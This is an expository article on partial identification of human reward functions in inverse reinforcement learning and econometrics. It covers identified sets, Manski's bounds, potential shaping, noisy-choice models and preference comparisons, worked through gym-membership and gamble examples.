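# Partial identification of human reward functions: what behaviour and choices can establish, and how an agent should act on the rest

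## What it means to know a reward function only up to a set

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how good the action is there by a particular person's standards. Reward learning is the attempt to infer this function from what people do and the choices they state. Computer scientists want the function in order to train machines to pursue what the person wants. Economists, who usually call it a utility function, want to predict how people would act and how well off they would be under arrangements nobody has tried yet. In both fields, many different reward functions usually fit everything the person has done or said, and would still fit even if the record were endless. Partial identification means keeping every reward function that fits and working out what is true under all of them.

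### Rewards, policies and models of behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. Take a driver crossing a city. The state is the junction where the car stands, together with the traffic around it. An action is a choice of road. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next junction and each traffic condition after each choice, and the reward function R scores every step, perhaps minus one for each minute and a little extra for a road with a view. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A course of events that starts in state s₀ with action a₀, leads to s₁, and so on, then has the return

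G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Roads jam unpredictably, so one policy can lead to many courses of events, and we compare policies by their average, or expected, return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Reinforcement learning looks for an optimal policy given a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function given that policy or samples of the behaviour it produces. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this inverse problem alongside its counterpart in econometrics, dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their economic example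 is Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had hardly varied, so past data gave no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the market would settle under other tax levels. Copying past behaviour could not have answered that question, which is the main reason to infer the reward.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires a model of behaviour, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function relates to what they do or say. The simplest model assumes that the person follows an optimal policy. Rawat and Rust point out that this model does not fit real data, because an MDP nearly always has a single best action in each state. An optimal driver would therefore turn the same way every time they were in the same state, and recorded drivers do not. Econometricians explain the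 variation by assuming that the driver sees things the researcher does not. A common alternative in machine learning is to treat the choice itself as random, with better actions more likely.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general structure. Let f be the function that takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward would produce. If the person's true reward is R*, a researcher with unlimited data knows f(R*) and nothing more. The identified set is then

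{ R : f(R) = f(R*) },

all the reward functions consistent with the data and the assumptions. Machine-learning papers call it the feasible set. Point identification is the special case in which it has exactly one member. The function f packs together the kind of data and the model of behaviour, so a change in either can change the set.

### Sampling error and failure of identification

Records of twelve of the driver's trips give a researcher a rough estimate of how often the driver turns left at the station. The estimate has sampling error, which another thousand trips would greatly reduce. A failure of identification can remain even if the researcher knows the driver's policy exactly. A driver who wants to save time and a driver who wants to save fuel may well take the same roads through this city, and in that case no number of trips through it will tell them apart.

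Since the 1940s, econometricians have distinguished uncertainty due to a finite sample from uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes the method Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1949 of pretending to know the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample could supply, and asking what would still be uncertain.

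Surveys provide the plainest case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that 67.1 per cent of households answered the main US labour force survey in July 2025. If we round this to 70 per cent and suppose that half of the households that answered have an income below some threshold, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if none of the other households are below it, to 65 per cent, if all of them are. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate would make both bounds more precise but leave the 30-point gap between them. Dominitz and Manski conclude that, in general, only a different type of data (say, administrative records on the people who did not answer) or a further assumption can close such a gap.

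Reward learning has the same gap. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a small numerical example with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The fitting routine used the exact policy and transition probabilities, and it found a reward whose optimal policy was close to the true policy. This result does little to identify the true reward, because other rewards produce the same policy. Sampling error cannot explain the ambiguity, because the inputs were exact rather than estimated from a sample.

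Stated choices can leave even more reward functions possible. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two items with limited attention and a default leaning towards one answer. Any list of rewards for the items fits the observed choice frequencies perfectly under some pattern of defaults. More comparisons, a larger model or a prior probability over rewards cannot fix this without a restriction on attention and defaults.

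The distinction has received more attention in econometrics than in reinforcement learning, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, attributes largely to working conditions. Econometricians mostly have records they cannot rerun, so their main worry is whether the data can distinguish the true model from its rivals. Reinforcement-learning researchers have their own simulators and can generate millions of trajectories, so they worry about whether the computation will finish. But reward learning lacks a simulator with a known reward.

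### Manski's programme

Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has worked since the late 1980s on what to do when identification fails. He writes that for most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing and added whatever assumptions would produce a single number. Manski instead starts with what the data imply under assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, then adds stronger assumptions and reports what more can be concluded from each.

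In the survey example, the weakest assumption is that the silent households could have any incomes at all, which gives an interval from 35 to 65 per cent. These bounds are sharp, meaning that they are the tightest the data and the assumptions imply, since any share between them could be the truth. The popular assumption at the other extreme is that incomes are missing at random, so that silent households are just like the ones that answered. This gives exactly 50 per cent, and all of the added precision comes from the assumption. An intermediate assumption, that the share among silent households is within 10 points of the share among the others, gives an interval from 47 to 53 per cent.

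Conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a principle Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Assumptions can also let us combine separate pieces of evidence. Manski imagines three clinicians whose patient records separately bound the probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, contributes nothing to this result. How useful a piece of evidence is depends on where its bounds fall relative to the others, and its width can be a poor guide.

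Without this discipline, competing strong assumptions can each give a different exact answer. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider the problem of judging a new law, as in research on capital punishment and the right to carry handguns. This requires estimating what the crime rate would have been in the places that adopted the law if they had not adopted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adopting region had a rate of 10 before the law, while the rate in a neighbouring region without the law rose from 6 to 9 over the same period. If the adopting region's rate would have stayed the same without the law, the answer is 10. If it would have matched the neighbour's rate, the answer is 9. If it would have risen by as much as the neighbour's did, the answer is 13. At most one of these figures can be right, and perhaps none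 is. Assuming only that one of these equalities holds to within some limit gives an interval, which is less precise but easier to believe.

The same trade-off exists for rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists several models of behaviour and the set of reward functions that each implies. In one, the person's policy is exactly optimal. In another, its expected return falls short of the optimum by at most t. The second set contains the first and grows with t, but the second model is more plausible for a human being.

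Critics of the programme complain that its bounds are often too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran reached the same conclusion about an early proposal of his own for such bounds. Manski answers that a wide interval reflects how little the evidence supports, and that narrowing it would require more data or stronger assumptions. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves much to judgement, because the Law of Decreasing Credibility ranks assumptions by strength without setting a point at which to stop adding them, and Manski concedes that "credibility" is hard to define. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats point identification as a possible result at the end of the process, not as the goal in itself.

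### Adding assumptions until one reward is left

Research on reward learning mostly selected a single reward instead of working with the whole set. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and called the large size of this set "degeneracy". They noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. To select one reward from the set, they used a rule of thumb, choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

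Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no sequence of experiments can rule out the zero reward, even when the researcher designs the environments. An algorithm also cannot be sure of detecting the zero reward when it is the true reward. A person who cares about nothing may happen to behave just like a person with definite aims, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes attribute it to someone who has aims.

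Selecting a single reward from the set is still the norm. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes much of the field as adding structure to make the problem well posed. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) estimates the identified set but says this "is not enough", because practical applications need a single reward and the set contains useless ones such as zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) accepts that behaviour only partially identifies the reward and adds a normalisation that selects one representative.

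Selecting one reward from the set can be reasonable because, as Skalse and colleagues stress, a unique reward is often unnecessary. If every member of the set has the same optimal policies in the environment where the machine will act, it makes no difference which one the designer picks, and a normalisation is just a convention for picking one. When the members recommend different things, Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing shows the selected reward leads to good results under the true one, and that the standard methods don't estimate how bad the results might be. Amin and Singh illustrate how a second experiment can also rule out the selected reward. They picture the identified set as a shaded region and the selected reward as a dot inside it, and the second experiment removes the part of the region that contains the dot.

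Manski has a more basic objection to how scientists in general choose among hypotheses. Milton Friedman advised choosing among equally well-supported hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, and admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. Manski complains that Friedman never explained why anyone should choose just one. Skalse and colleagues side with Manski, and describe the set of reward functions that each kind of data leaves possible instead of making assumptions to pick one.

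### Four outcomes and one choice

Suppose a person faces four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, and likes A best and D least. Amin and Singh prove, for rewards attached to states, that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant changes no optimal policy in any environment, so they rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1. For instance, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. We can therefore let A be worth 1 and D worth 0, assuming the person is not indifferent between all four. B is worth x and C is worth y, both unknown and between 0 and 1. Each pair (x, y) is one reward function, and before there are any data, the identified set is the whole unit square.

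The person now faces a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.6 and D otherwise, and takes B. As an MDP this is about as small as they come, one decision followed by an outcome. The gamble has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the person maximises expected value, then

x ≥ 0.6.

The identified set shrinks from the square to a strip on its right-hand side, with area 0.4. The sharp bounds on x are 0.6 and 1. Those on y are still 0 and 1, because the choice did not involve C.

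If the person sometimes misspeaks, repeating the question a few times will establish that B really is the preferred option, but even ten thousand repetitions will not move the edge of the strip, at least if the slips are unrelated to how strong the preference is. Every reward function in the strip ranks B above an even chance of A or D, so that conclusion is already safe. The reward functions disagree about B and C. At x = 0.6 and y = 1, the person is better off with C by 0.4, while at x = 1 and y = 0, the person is better off with B by 1.

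Ng and Russell's rule of thumb would select the reward that gives the observed choice the largest margin. The margin in favour of B is x − 0.6, which is largest at x = 1, so the rule makes B exactly as good as the best outcome, even though the one observed choice fits x = 0.6 equally well. The margin does not depend on y, so the rule gives no basis for choosing its value. A machine acting on the selected reward would keep B rather than accept a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of A and a 1 per cent chance of D. If the person's x is 0.6, that refusal loses them 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

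## What observed behaviour reveals

A choice between B and a gamble is over once the person has made it, but most actions also change the choices that come later, and people put up with unpleasant things for the sake of what follows. A researcher who observes an action must therefore divide the credit for it between its immediate reward and the future it leads to. Behaviour in a single environment cannot determine that division. How much else it can determine depends on the model of behaviour.

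A two-state example shows this. Suppose a person is either a gym member or not, and decides each month whether to be a member the next month. The researcher wants to find four rewards: o for staying out, j for joining, m for remaining a member and q for quitting. The discount factor is 0.9. The researcher has unlimited data and so knows p(a | s), the exact probability that the person takes action a in state s.

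Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, averaged over the possible next states s′. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The expected return from taking action a once and following the policy afterwards is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

The advantage of action a, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what the policy would have done.

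### A person who never errs

A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any state. Ng and Russell turned this condition into a list of inequalities on the reward. They attached rewards to states, so R is a column with one number per state. They labelled the actions so that the person takes action 1 in every state, and wrote P_a for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a.

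The derivation is short, and Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out its main step. The value of the person's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Since R(s) arrives whatever the person does in s, actions differ only in where they lead. Action 1 is therefore best exactly when P₁V is at least as large as P_aV in every state, for every other action a. Substituting for V gives

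(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a other than 1.

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) of these inequalities, each linear in R with zero on the right. Any non-negative multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. It contains R = 0, the degenerate solution that troubled Ng and Russell. It also contains every constant reward, positive or negative, because each row of P₁ and P_a sums to one, so the constant cancels.

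The cone can be surprisingly small. If the person joins whenever they are out and then stays, the inequalities reduce to R(member) ≥ R(out), which is sensible enough. Now take someone who never changes status, staying out if out and in if in. The inequalities demand R(out) ≥ R(member) and also R(member) ≥ R(out), so the only explanation is complete indifference. That verdict comes from attaching rewards to states, which leaves nowhere to record the bother of joining or quitting. With the four separate rewards, the values are V(out) = 10o and V(member) = 10m, and the same behaviour requires only

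j + 9m ≤ 10o and q + 9o ≤ 10m.

Any reward that makes the two kinds of staying equally good, and both kinds of changing no better, will do.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general solution for rewards that depend on both state and action. They work with tasks of fixed length, but the discounted version has the same form:

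r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s, a).

Here V is any list of numbers, one per state. The gap g(s, a) is zero for the actions the person takes and any non-negative number for the rest. Metelli and colleagues point out that it matters which actions the person takes, but not how often. An optimal person who sometimes takes each of two roads must be indifferent between them, whether the split is 60–40 or 99–1.

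Skalse and colleagues prove the matching result for a person who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action this person never takes must be strictly worse than the ones they do take. This rules out the zero reward, which makes all actions equally good, unless the person takes every action in every state. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be demanding to assume a person takes every optimal action. If the assumption is false, the learned reward will treat some optimal actions as bad, but it will not make a bad action optimal, so a machine that only has to act well in the same environment will do just as well with it.

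### Potential shaping

The free numbers V(s) in that formula come from a change to the reward that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way of helping machines learn faster. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential function, and replace R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential shaping. In the gym example, let Φ be 2 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Joining then gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, quitting loses 2, and staying a member loses 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The change works like a loan that the person takes out on joining, pays interest on each month and repays on quitting. No sequence of joining and quitting can make a profit from it.

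To prove this in general, add up the extra terms along any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as N grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the person does. Since V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), each action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is unchanged, and the best actions remain the same.

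This argument does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change certain to preserve the optimal policies when we know nothing more about the environment. In one known environment, many other changes preserve them, because the gaps g(s, a) can grow or shrink freely as long as they stay above zero.

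### A person who errs less when more is at stake

Two common models of behaviour give every action some probability, with worse actions less likely. In one of them, the Boltzmann-rational model, p(a | s) is proportional to exp(A(s, a)/λ), where A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s relative to an optimal policy, and λ > 0 sets the amount of noise. If one action's advantage is greater than another's by λ, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to take the better action as the other.

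The maximum causal entropy model uses the same exponential rule with different values. The person maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their own choices, a measure of how evenly they spread their probability over the actions. Their values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

and they choose with probability p(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). A Boltzmann-rational person plans as though they will never make another mistake, while this one takes their future randomness into account.

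Skalse and colleagues prove that under either model, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. Successor-state redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The identified set therefore contains exactly the rewards that these two changes can produce from the true one.

That shaping leaves the policy alone is easy to prove. For the Boltzmann-rational person we have already done it, because the policy depends only on advantages and shaping does not alter them. For the maximum causal entropy person, try Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s) as the values under the shaped reward. The right-hand side of the first equation becomes

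r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

as it should. In the second equation, subtracting Φ(s) from every Q(s, a) subtracts Φ(s) from the result. Both equations hold, and they have only one solution, so these really are the new values. Q − V has not changed, and neither has the policy.

The other half says that nothing else remains free. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities and rearranging gives

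r(s, a) = λ log p(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that each choice of V in this formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Two such rewards share the term λ log p(a | s), so they can differ only through V, and a difference in V is a potential function with its sign reversed. There are nk expected rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because its probabilities add up to one in each state. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state, which matches the free choice of V.

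This formula has a known quantity where the formula for an optimal person has an unknown gap g(s, a). A person who sometimes errs is therefore more informative to observe than one who never does. The frequency of their mistakes measures how much worse the mistaken actions are, whereas optimal behaviour reveals only that the avoided actions are no better.

All this extra information depends on the exponential rule and on knowing λ. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves every probability the same, so a researcher who does not know λ cannot recover the scale of the reward. The Boltzmann-rational formula uses log p(a | s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in that state, while the other model's formula uses log p(a | s) alone. The two models' identified sets therefore usually contain different reward functions, although they allow the same kinds of change.

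Successor-state redistribution remains because the policy depends on rewards only through their average over next states. Suppose a driver takes a road that is equally likely to be clear or jammed. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 4 when clear and −2 when jammed, so the two lead to the same decisions, though they may not if the odds of a jam change. The reward for a transition that cannot happen can be anything. Skalse and colleagues show that even a researcher who could observe Q directly would face this ambiguity, although Q would remove the ambiguity from reward shaping. Redistribution disappears if we assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, but for the driver that means assuming that a jam is no worse than a clear road once the choice is made.

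### A person within t of the best

The model that allows a shortfall of up to t in expected return does not specify a pattern of mistakes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists it among the commonly used models.

To write it down, let d(s, a) be the occupancy measure of the observed policy, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action. The expected return is then the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions. If d′ is the occupancy measure of some other policy, the model requires

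Σ [d′(s, a) − d(s, a)] r(s, a) ≤ t

for every such d′. It is enough to check the policies that take one fixed action in each state, because one of them is always optimal. Each condition is still linear in the reward, and with t = 0 we are back to a person whose return is the best possible.

With t above zero, the set is no longer a cone. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies the shortfall too, so a large enough multiple can push the shortfall above t. Dividing any reward by a large enough number always brings it into the set. Suppose a person starts outside the gym and never joins, and the candidate reward is 1 for each month of continued membership and 0 for everything else. Joining would have earned 0.9 × 10 = 9, so t = 5 rules this reward out. Dividing it by ten reduces the shortfall to 0.9, which is allowed. A tolerance of 5 is therefore meaningful only once the researcher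 fixes the scale of the reward, for instance by requiring every reward to be between −1 and 1. Even then, the set keeps every reward function whose numbers are small enough, because any behaviour then comes within t of the best.

### States the person never enters

So far the researcher has known the policy in every state, but a record of behaviour covers only the states the person has been in. Under the two models of random error, this makes little difference if the record is long enough. Every action has some chance of being chosen, so the person eventually enters every state that any sequence of actions could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the only additional rewards left undetermined are those outside these states. However, reaching them all can take a very long time. If joining the gym is worse than staying out by 20λ, the person joins about once in forty million years.

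If a person acts optimally, watching them for longer doesn't reveal their rewards in states they never visit. In the gym example, suppose that o = 0 and the person starts outside and never joins. They might hate being a member, but m could also be 100, which makes membership worth 1,000 if quitting is no better than staying. Never joining is still optimal as long as j is −900 or lower, because joining then yields at most −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. Skalse and colleagues' theorem for this case similarly allows rewards in the unvisited states to take any values, provided that the rewards for actions leading there compensate for them. Lazzati and Metelli define the identified set accordingly, imposing conditions only in the states that the observed policy visits.

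If a machine enrolled this person without putting them through the steps of joining, it would be acting on m, and their behaviour has revealed nothing about m.

### The same result in econometrics

Economists arrived at the same ambiguity differently, by attributing variation in choices to factors the researcher can't see. Each month the person observes the state x, which the researcher also sees, and a private shock ε_a for each action, such as a sore knee or an invitation from a friend. The person then chooses the action with the largest sum of payoff, shock and discounted future value. Economists call the reward the payoff and write it as π_a(x), and they write β for the discount factor we have called γ.

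Researchers usually assume a distribution for the shocks, most often the type I extreme value distribution, which gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model with λ = 1. The inverse problem is therefore the same in both literatures.

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not identify the payoffs in these models, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how far identification falls short. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from a compact version of the result:

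π_a = M_a π_J + b_a, with M_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

Here π_a is the column of payoffs for action a, one for each state. J is a reference action, which the researcher may choose freely, and π_J is its column of payoffs. F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, which Ng and Russell call P_a. The researcher knows every term in the column b_a. With extreme value shocks, b_a is ln p_a − M_a ln p_J, where ln p_a lists the log probability of choosing a in each state.

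To derive the formula, let V be the column of values before the person has seen the month's shocks. For every action a,

V = π_a + βF_aV + ψ_a.

The term ψ_a corrects for the times when a is not the action the person wants, and it depends only on the choice probabilities and the distribution of the shocks. Rearranging gives π_a + ψ_a = (I − βF_a)V. Solving this equation for V with the reference action J, then substituting the solution into the equation for a, gives the formula, with b_a = M_aψ_J − ψ_a. If β is zero, M_a is the identity matrix and, with extreme value shocks, the difference between two payoffs is the log odds of the two choices.

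Once the researcher picks π_J, the formula determines all the other payoffs. The data don't restrict π_J, so there is one free number per state, as before.

It is also the same freedom. Suppose we add a column Δ to π_J. To keep the choice probabilities unchanged, the formula then adds M_aΔ to every other π_a. Define Φ = −(I − βF_J)⁻¹Δ. It follows that

Δ = βF_JΦ − Φ and M_aΔ = −(I − βF_a)Φ = βF_aΦ − Φ.

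Each of these is the expected value of βΦ(next state) − Φ(state) under the relevant action, which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. Because I − βF_J is invertible, every Δ corresponds to exactly one Φ, so an economist who chooses payoffs for the reference action is also choosing a potential function.

Now give the gym-goer some numbers. When out, they join with probability 0.27, and when a member, they stay with probability 0.73, so the log odds of being a member next month are −1 and 1. Let the reference action be to be out next month, with payoffs o and q. M_a for the other action has the rows (1.9, −0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), and b_a has the entries −1.9 and 0.1. The formula becomes

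j = 1.9o − 0.9q − 1.9,

m = 0.9o + 0.1q + 0.1.

Two members of the identified set are especially instructive.

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out (o) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join (j) | −1.9 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Remain a member (m) | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Quit (q) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Under the first reward, the person mildly enjoys the gym and finds joining a great nuisance. Under the second, they mildly dislike the gym, join easily and find quitting a great nuisance. The last column is the loan from earlier, with Φ equal to 2 for a member. Both rewards always produce the same joining and quitting, although only the first implies that the gym does this person any good. Abolishing the cancellation paperwork would make a good deal of difference to the person under the second reward, but none under the first.

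The person's behaviour still establishes the total nuisance of joining and then quitting, but not how that total divides between the two. If we measure the nuisance of joining by m − j and the nuisance of quitting by o − q, the two formulas make these add up to 2 whatever o and q are.

The same problem arises when economists study firms entering and leaving markets. They usually assume that staying out pays nothing and that the scrap value, whatever a firm recovers when it closes, is also zero, as in the first reward in the table. Kalouptsidi and colleagues observe that this assumption is hard to check because data on scrap values are extremely rare, and that wrongly setting the scrap value to zero makes entry look cheaper than it is. In the gym example, if quitting actually brought a refund worth 1, m would be 0.2 and j would be −2.8, so the nuisance of joining would be 3 instead of the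 2 that the usual assumption gives. Kalouptsidi and colleagues keep the whole set of possible rewards and compute bounds from it.

All of this assumes that the discount factor, β, is known, but choices do not identify that either. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) count β as one more unknown on top of the free payoffs, so a researcher needs n + 1 further restrictions in all. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and o and q are still zero, the same behaviour implies that a month of membership is worth 0.5 to the gym-goer, five times as much as before. Most studies fix β between 0.9 and 0.99, although those that estimate it often find lower values.

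Hao and colleagues instead use restrictions from economic theory. They studied the crops that farmers in Story County, Iowa, chose between 2012 and 2023. For a group that planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, they assumed that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. With that assumption alone, they could place the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the range most studies assume.

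## What comparisons and stated choices reveal

The person who never joined the gym revealed nothing about how good membership would be for them. A researcher can try to find out by describing two courses of events, one with a month of membership and one without, and asking which the person would rather have. The person doesn't need to have experienced either. Corrections and emergency stops are also stated choices, but comparisons between two courses of events are the simplest kind, and developers of language models collect them in bulk.

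### From frequencies to differences in return

The usual model of behaviour for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It applies the exponential rule for noisy choices to just two options. If two courses have returns G₁ and G₂, the person chooses the first with probability

p = exp(G₁/λ) / [exp(G₁/λ) + exp(G₂/λ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)/λ)),

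where λ again sets the amount of noise. Two equally good courses each get half of the answers. A course that is better by λ gets 73 per cent, and one that is better by 3λ gets 95 per cent. Solving for the returns gives

G₁ − G₂ = λ log[p/(1 − p)].

A researcher with unlimited answers and a known λ therefore learns the exact difference in return between any two courses of action the person compares. The level of the returns stays unknown, because adding 5 to both would not change any answer.

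How far these differences determine the reward depends on which courses the researcher can show. Skalse and colleagues first allow fragments of any length, including a fragment with no steps at all, whose return is 0. Comparing a single step from s to s′ with the empty fragment gives

R(s, a, s′) = λ log[p/(1 − p)],

so the researcher can read off the rewards one at a time, and only those for impossible transitions remain unknown. Potential shaping and successor-state redistribution, which both survive unlimited observation of behaviour, are gone. Redistribution disappears because the person now judges an outcome and not an action. A driver can compare a clear run with a jam directly, and so reveal the reward for each.

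Comparisons can help distinguish the two reward functions in the gym example that produced the same joining and quitting. Joining is worth −1.9 under the first and −0.1 under the second. If the person is asked to compare a month in which they join with a month in which they stay out, which is worth 0 under both, and λ is 1, they choose joining 13 per cent of the time under the first reward function and 48 per cent under the second.

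It is odd to ask someone to compare a month with nothing at all, and Skalse and colleagues note that their result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. If both fragments always have the same number of steps and are discounted in the same way, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any answers. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but may not be in one that can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever.

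Suppose instead that the researcher shows only whole courses, from a starting state onwards. Shaping lowers the return of each course by Φ at its starting state. If Φ is the same in every possible starting state, all the returns fall by the same amount and the researcher cannot detect the change from comparisons. The two gym rewards differ by a potential of 0 for non-members and 2 for members, so if everyone starts outside the gym, each whole course has the same return under both. If some people start as members, the researcher can ask the person to compare lifelong membership with a life outside the gym. Membership is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, while a life outside is worth 0 under both. The person would choose membership 73 per cent of the time under the first and 27 per cent under the second.

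Skalse and colleagues prove that the only remaining ambiguity is this restricted kind of shaping and the rewards for transitions nobody can reach. Suppose two reward functions differ by the same constant on every whole course. If two courses share the same beginning up to a state s, the reward functions differ equally on that beginning, so they must also differ by the same amount on both continuations. This amount depends only on s, so call it Φ(s). On a step from s to s′, the reward functions must therefore differ by Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which is potential shaping.

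Even a judge who could state the exact return of every whole course would add only the missing constant. That constant doesn't matter for choosing a policy in the same environment, because the differences in return already determine which policies are best.

### Order without size

If the person never makes a mistake, p is always 1, 0 or one half, so the answers show which course is better but the formula can't measure by how much. As with behaviour, the information about size comes from the person's mistakes.

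The order of a person's preferences sometimes also determines the relative size of the rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the person is indifferent between doing b once and doing a twice in a row, then b must be worth 1.9 times as much as a, and only the overall scale remains free. Other environments offer no such trade-off. If a single good event can happen once, followed by nothing of value, error-free comparisons reveal only that the event is good. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the two extremes for comparisons of fragments. The answers determine the rewards up to a positive multiple at best, and at worst only their order and where zero falls in that order.

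When outcomes are uncertain, the best action can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. In a counterexample from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0, while a risky action gives either −10 or a prize w, with equal probability. The risky action's expected reward is 0.5 if w is 11 and −0.5 if w is 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. In both cases the person prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their answers about these outcomes are identical. The identified set therefore contains every positive w, including values on both sides of 10, where the best action changes.

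Asking about the gamble itself solves the problem. A person who maximises expected reward accepts it if w is 11 and refuses it if w is 9. The researcher can then vary the chance of winning, q, until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the safe action. At that point qw = 10(1 − q), so

w = 10(1 − q)/q.

Indifference at q = 0.476 means that w is 11, and at q = 0.526 that it is 9. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, choices between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) likewise determine utilities up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this idea to lotteries over whole courses. Choices between these lotteries determine the reward up to a positive multiple, shaping with equal potentials at the starting states, and the rewards for unreachable transitions. None of these affects the best policy in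 that environment.

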